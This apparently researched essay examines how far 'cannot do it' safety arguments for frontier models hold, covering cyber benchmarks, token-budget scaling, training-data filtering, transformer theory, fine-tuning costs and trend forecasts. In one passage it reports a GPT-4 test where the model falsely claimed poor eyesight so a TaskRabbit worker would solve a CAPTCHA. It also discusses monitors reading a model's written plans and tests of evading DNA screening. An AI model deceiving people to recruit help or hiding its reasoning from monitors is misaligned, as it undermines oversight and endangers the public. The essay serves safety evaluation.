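Irregular's comparison isolates the effect of the new model fairly well, because Astra and Sol attempted the same version of the same challenges. Success on the challenges rated easy rose from 14% to 63%. But new weights don't always come with a new name. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model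 to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An inability claim about "Mythos Preview" would therefore have needed to specify which version it meant.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of general reasoning, help separate the effect of a new model from the effect of a better setup. The test consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the solver has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so the adapted setup accounts for the last 29.7 points. A developer who had used only the standard setup could have sincerely reported that the model was unable to finish the test.

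AISI's hacking tests show the effect of run-time computing most clearly. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each attempt, because tokens cost money. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and Irregular raised their caps far above the usual levels. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved at 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

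In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 percentage points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the success rate kept rising at that pace, it would reach 50% at around 650 million tokens. AISI's most expensive runs at 50 million tokens cost less than $60, so a run 13 times as long should cost less than $800. The success rate may well level off before then, but a model that succeeds 5% of the time could need only a few hundred dollars more per run to reach 50%.

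Like METR, AISI estimates how long a task a model can complete (its *time horizon*), but it uses a success rate of 80% rather than 50%. In July 2026 it estimated the time horizon of the best models at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

This is partly because longer tasks take more tokens, just as they take a person more hours, as the forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a long attack may be able to finish it with more. The cause makes no difference to a safety argument, since an attacker won't stop at the evaluator's token limit.

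More tokens don't help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised six models' token budgets on five tests outside cybersecurity and averaged the gains.

| Test | Usual token budget | New budget | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
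| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On HealthBench, raising the budget about 600-fold barely improved scores, so a low score with that setup probably reflects the model rather than the budget. On the same study's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. Gains on FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the study used only 12 of its problems, so the average gain is a rough estimate.

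Feedback also affects how much extra tokens help. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 15.5 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, but 8.3 when they didn't. A hacker with a practice machine gets this feedback automatically.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually gain more from large budgets, mostly because they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. A test with a fixed cap therefore underestimates new models more than old ones. The error grows as models approach the threshold, when a developer most needs an accurate result.

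Measurements like these put a dollar figure on part of the inability argument, which usually has none. Irregular measures the *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a model attempts a task 10 times at $50 per run and succeeds 3 times, each success costs about $167, which a developer can compare with an attacker's budget. The cost per success remains unknown for a task that the model has never completed.

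### Training data without the hazardous knowledge

Researchers have tried in several ways to explain why a model lacks an ability, for example by showing that it never learned the necessary facts, rather than relying only on failed tests.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from models' training data. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights, did much worse than models trained on unfiltered data on questions related to biological threats, and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted relearning the knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier methods, which train a finished model to suppress what it knows, failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

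This is better evidence than a failed red team because it explains the failure. A clever prompt can bring out hidden knowledge, but the filtered model never had the knowledge. The model could still acquire it, though, as Lewis could learn Finnish and an ape could not.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use the missing information when it was put in the prompt, which is the main weakness of filtering. A search engine or a malicious user with a textbook can therefore supply what the filter removed, unless the information is hard to find. Filtering is also poorly suited to hacking, because much of that ability comes from general programming skill, which a developer couldn't filter out and still sell the model to programmers. A much stronger model might also work out the missing facts from the ordinary biology it was allowed to learn, and experiments on small models can't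 rule this out.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A theorem would support a "cannot" claim more strongly than any experiment, and there are theorems about what language models can't do. Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with realistic numerical precision can compute in one pass only what a certain kind of fixed-depth circuit can compute, however long the input.

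Suppose somebody shuffles five cups n times and a model has to give their final order. In one pass, the model can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Each layer halves the length of the list, so twenty layers can handle 2^20 shuffles, or about a million, but the method fails on longer lists. Theorists believe, but haven't proved, that no fixed number of layers is enough for every n. The limit therefore rests on a theorem plus a hardness assumption, and at twenty layers it matters only for lists of more than about a million shuffles.

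A model can also avoid the limit by writing down intermediate results. It can note the order of the cups after the first shuffle, read its note, apply the second shuffle, and continue. Each step is easy, and the number of steps can grow with the list. Merrill and Sabharwal's second paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proves that transformers allowed a polynomial number of such steps can solve exactly the problems in P, which are the ones ordinary computers can solve efficiently. So the theorem about single passes rules out very little for a model that reasons step by step, as all the leading ones do.

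The single-pass limit is more useful to someone who monitors a model. If a model must write out its reasoning to plan an attack, a monitor can read the plan. How much a model can do without writing therefore matters for safety, but the theorem doesn't give a practical number for it. OpenAI reports that British government testers found Astra much better than Sol at reasoning within a single pass. The testers had little time, and some of their mathematics problems may have been in Astra's training data. The theorem applies equally to both models, so it couldn't have been used to predict such an improvement.

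### The price of fine-tuning

For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, developers could claim that giving the model a dangerous ability takes more training than an attacker can afford. In 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested a version of this claim by fine-tuning the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still performed below OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High. The test showed that one skilled team's best effort wasn't enough, but it didn't establish the minimum cost of succeeding.

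The fine-tuning that *Deep Ignorance* withstood can be priced roughly. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so 300 million tokens on a model of 6.9 billion weights take

6 × 6.9 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^8 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations.

A modern AI chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in under nine hours, which would cost about $26 at $3 an hour. The attacker's obstacle would be collecting 300 million tokens of suitable text, not computing, and anyone who could collect that much might not need the model.

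Undoing this kind of protection can't cost more than training a replacement model with the hazardous data left in. For this small model, trained on about 550 billion tokens, a replacement would take about 1,800 times as much computing, or about $47,000. The limit is higher for larger models, which cost more to replace. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows for 10^25 operations of extra training, which would cost about $21 million on the same assumptions. If computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, as Epoch AI estimates for AI chips, the same training will cost about $350,000 in ten years.

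Cheaper chips are only part of the problem. Epoch AI points out that better training lets small models match larger, older ones, for example by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. An attacker can also make up for a weaker model by using more computing at run time. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training computation takes about 25 times as much computation at run time. The ratio is less favorable on long, hard tasks, and the gains eventually level off, so extra run-time computing can't give a small model every ability.

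An attacker may not need to fine-tune a model. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in AISI's hacking tests. By July 2026, AISI found that the gap had narrowed, to about four months according to The Decoder. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the sudden gains of Mythos Preview. If they do, making today's open model expensive to modify protects people only until the next one is released.

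### Materials and hands

Some harms require things that text can't supply. The IAEA treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a nuclear bomb. A model may give detailed information about bombs, but it can't supply the uranium. This limit doesn't depend on elicitation or token budgets, and it will apply to the next model as well.

This limit applies only to the model, however, and a misuse scenario always includes a person who can do the physical work. The argument therefore works only if the material is also hard for that person to get. It is strong for uranium, because governments guard it and making it takes large industrial plants, but weaker for biology. OpenAI thinks hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it tests whether models can coach people through failed experiments.

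Controls on materials can depend on what attackers know. Companies that synthesize DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested whether a version of Astra without refusal training could get around this screening. Its average score was almost the same as Sol's, 0.728 against 0.726. But one of its answers was the first from any model to earn full marks on both of SecureBio's criteria. Expert reviewers doubted that the method would be practical.

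A model acting on its own would have to find human helpers, and they needn't know what they are helping with. In a 2023 test of GPT-4, a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit solved a puzzle meant to keep out bots after the model claimed to have poor eyesight, though researchers had assisted the model. If a model can recruit helpers, the claim that it can't do something because it has no hands depends on a judgement about how often people will refuse, ask questions or call the police.

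### Forecasts from trends

Developers can also argue that a model is safely below a threshold because progress is steady and the threshold is still some way off, but such forecasts can be wrong. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. It revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded both trends.

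Suppose a developer in September 2025 had judged models safe as long as their horizon was under an hour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that month, had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens. An hour was 1.9 doublings away, so models would reach it in December 2026 by the first estimate and in June 2026 by the second. AISI's July figure for the best models, which dated from April, was already about two hours with the same token budget.

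The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. That check can show whether one odd data point is distorting the trend, but not whether the next model will follow it. In May, AISI wrote that it didn't know whether the two new models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and warned that its curve was neither a prediction nor a law.

The token budget affected the answer even more than the choice of trend. For models released over the previous year, the curve was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. With the larger budget, the same models' horizon was 14 hours, well past the developer's one-hour limit.

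A trend can still help a developer decide when to test again. If the fastest plausible doubling time is three months and a model is two doublings below the threshold, its successors could reach the threshold in six months. The next test should come well before then, with a token budget large enough that increasing it further no longer raises scores.
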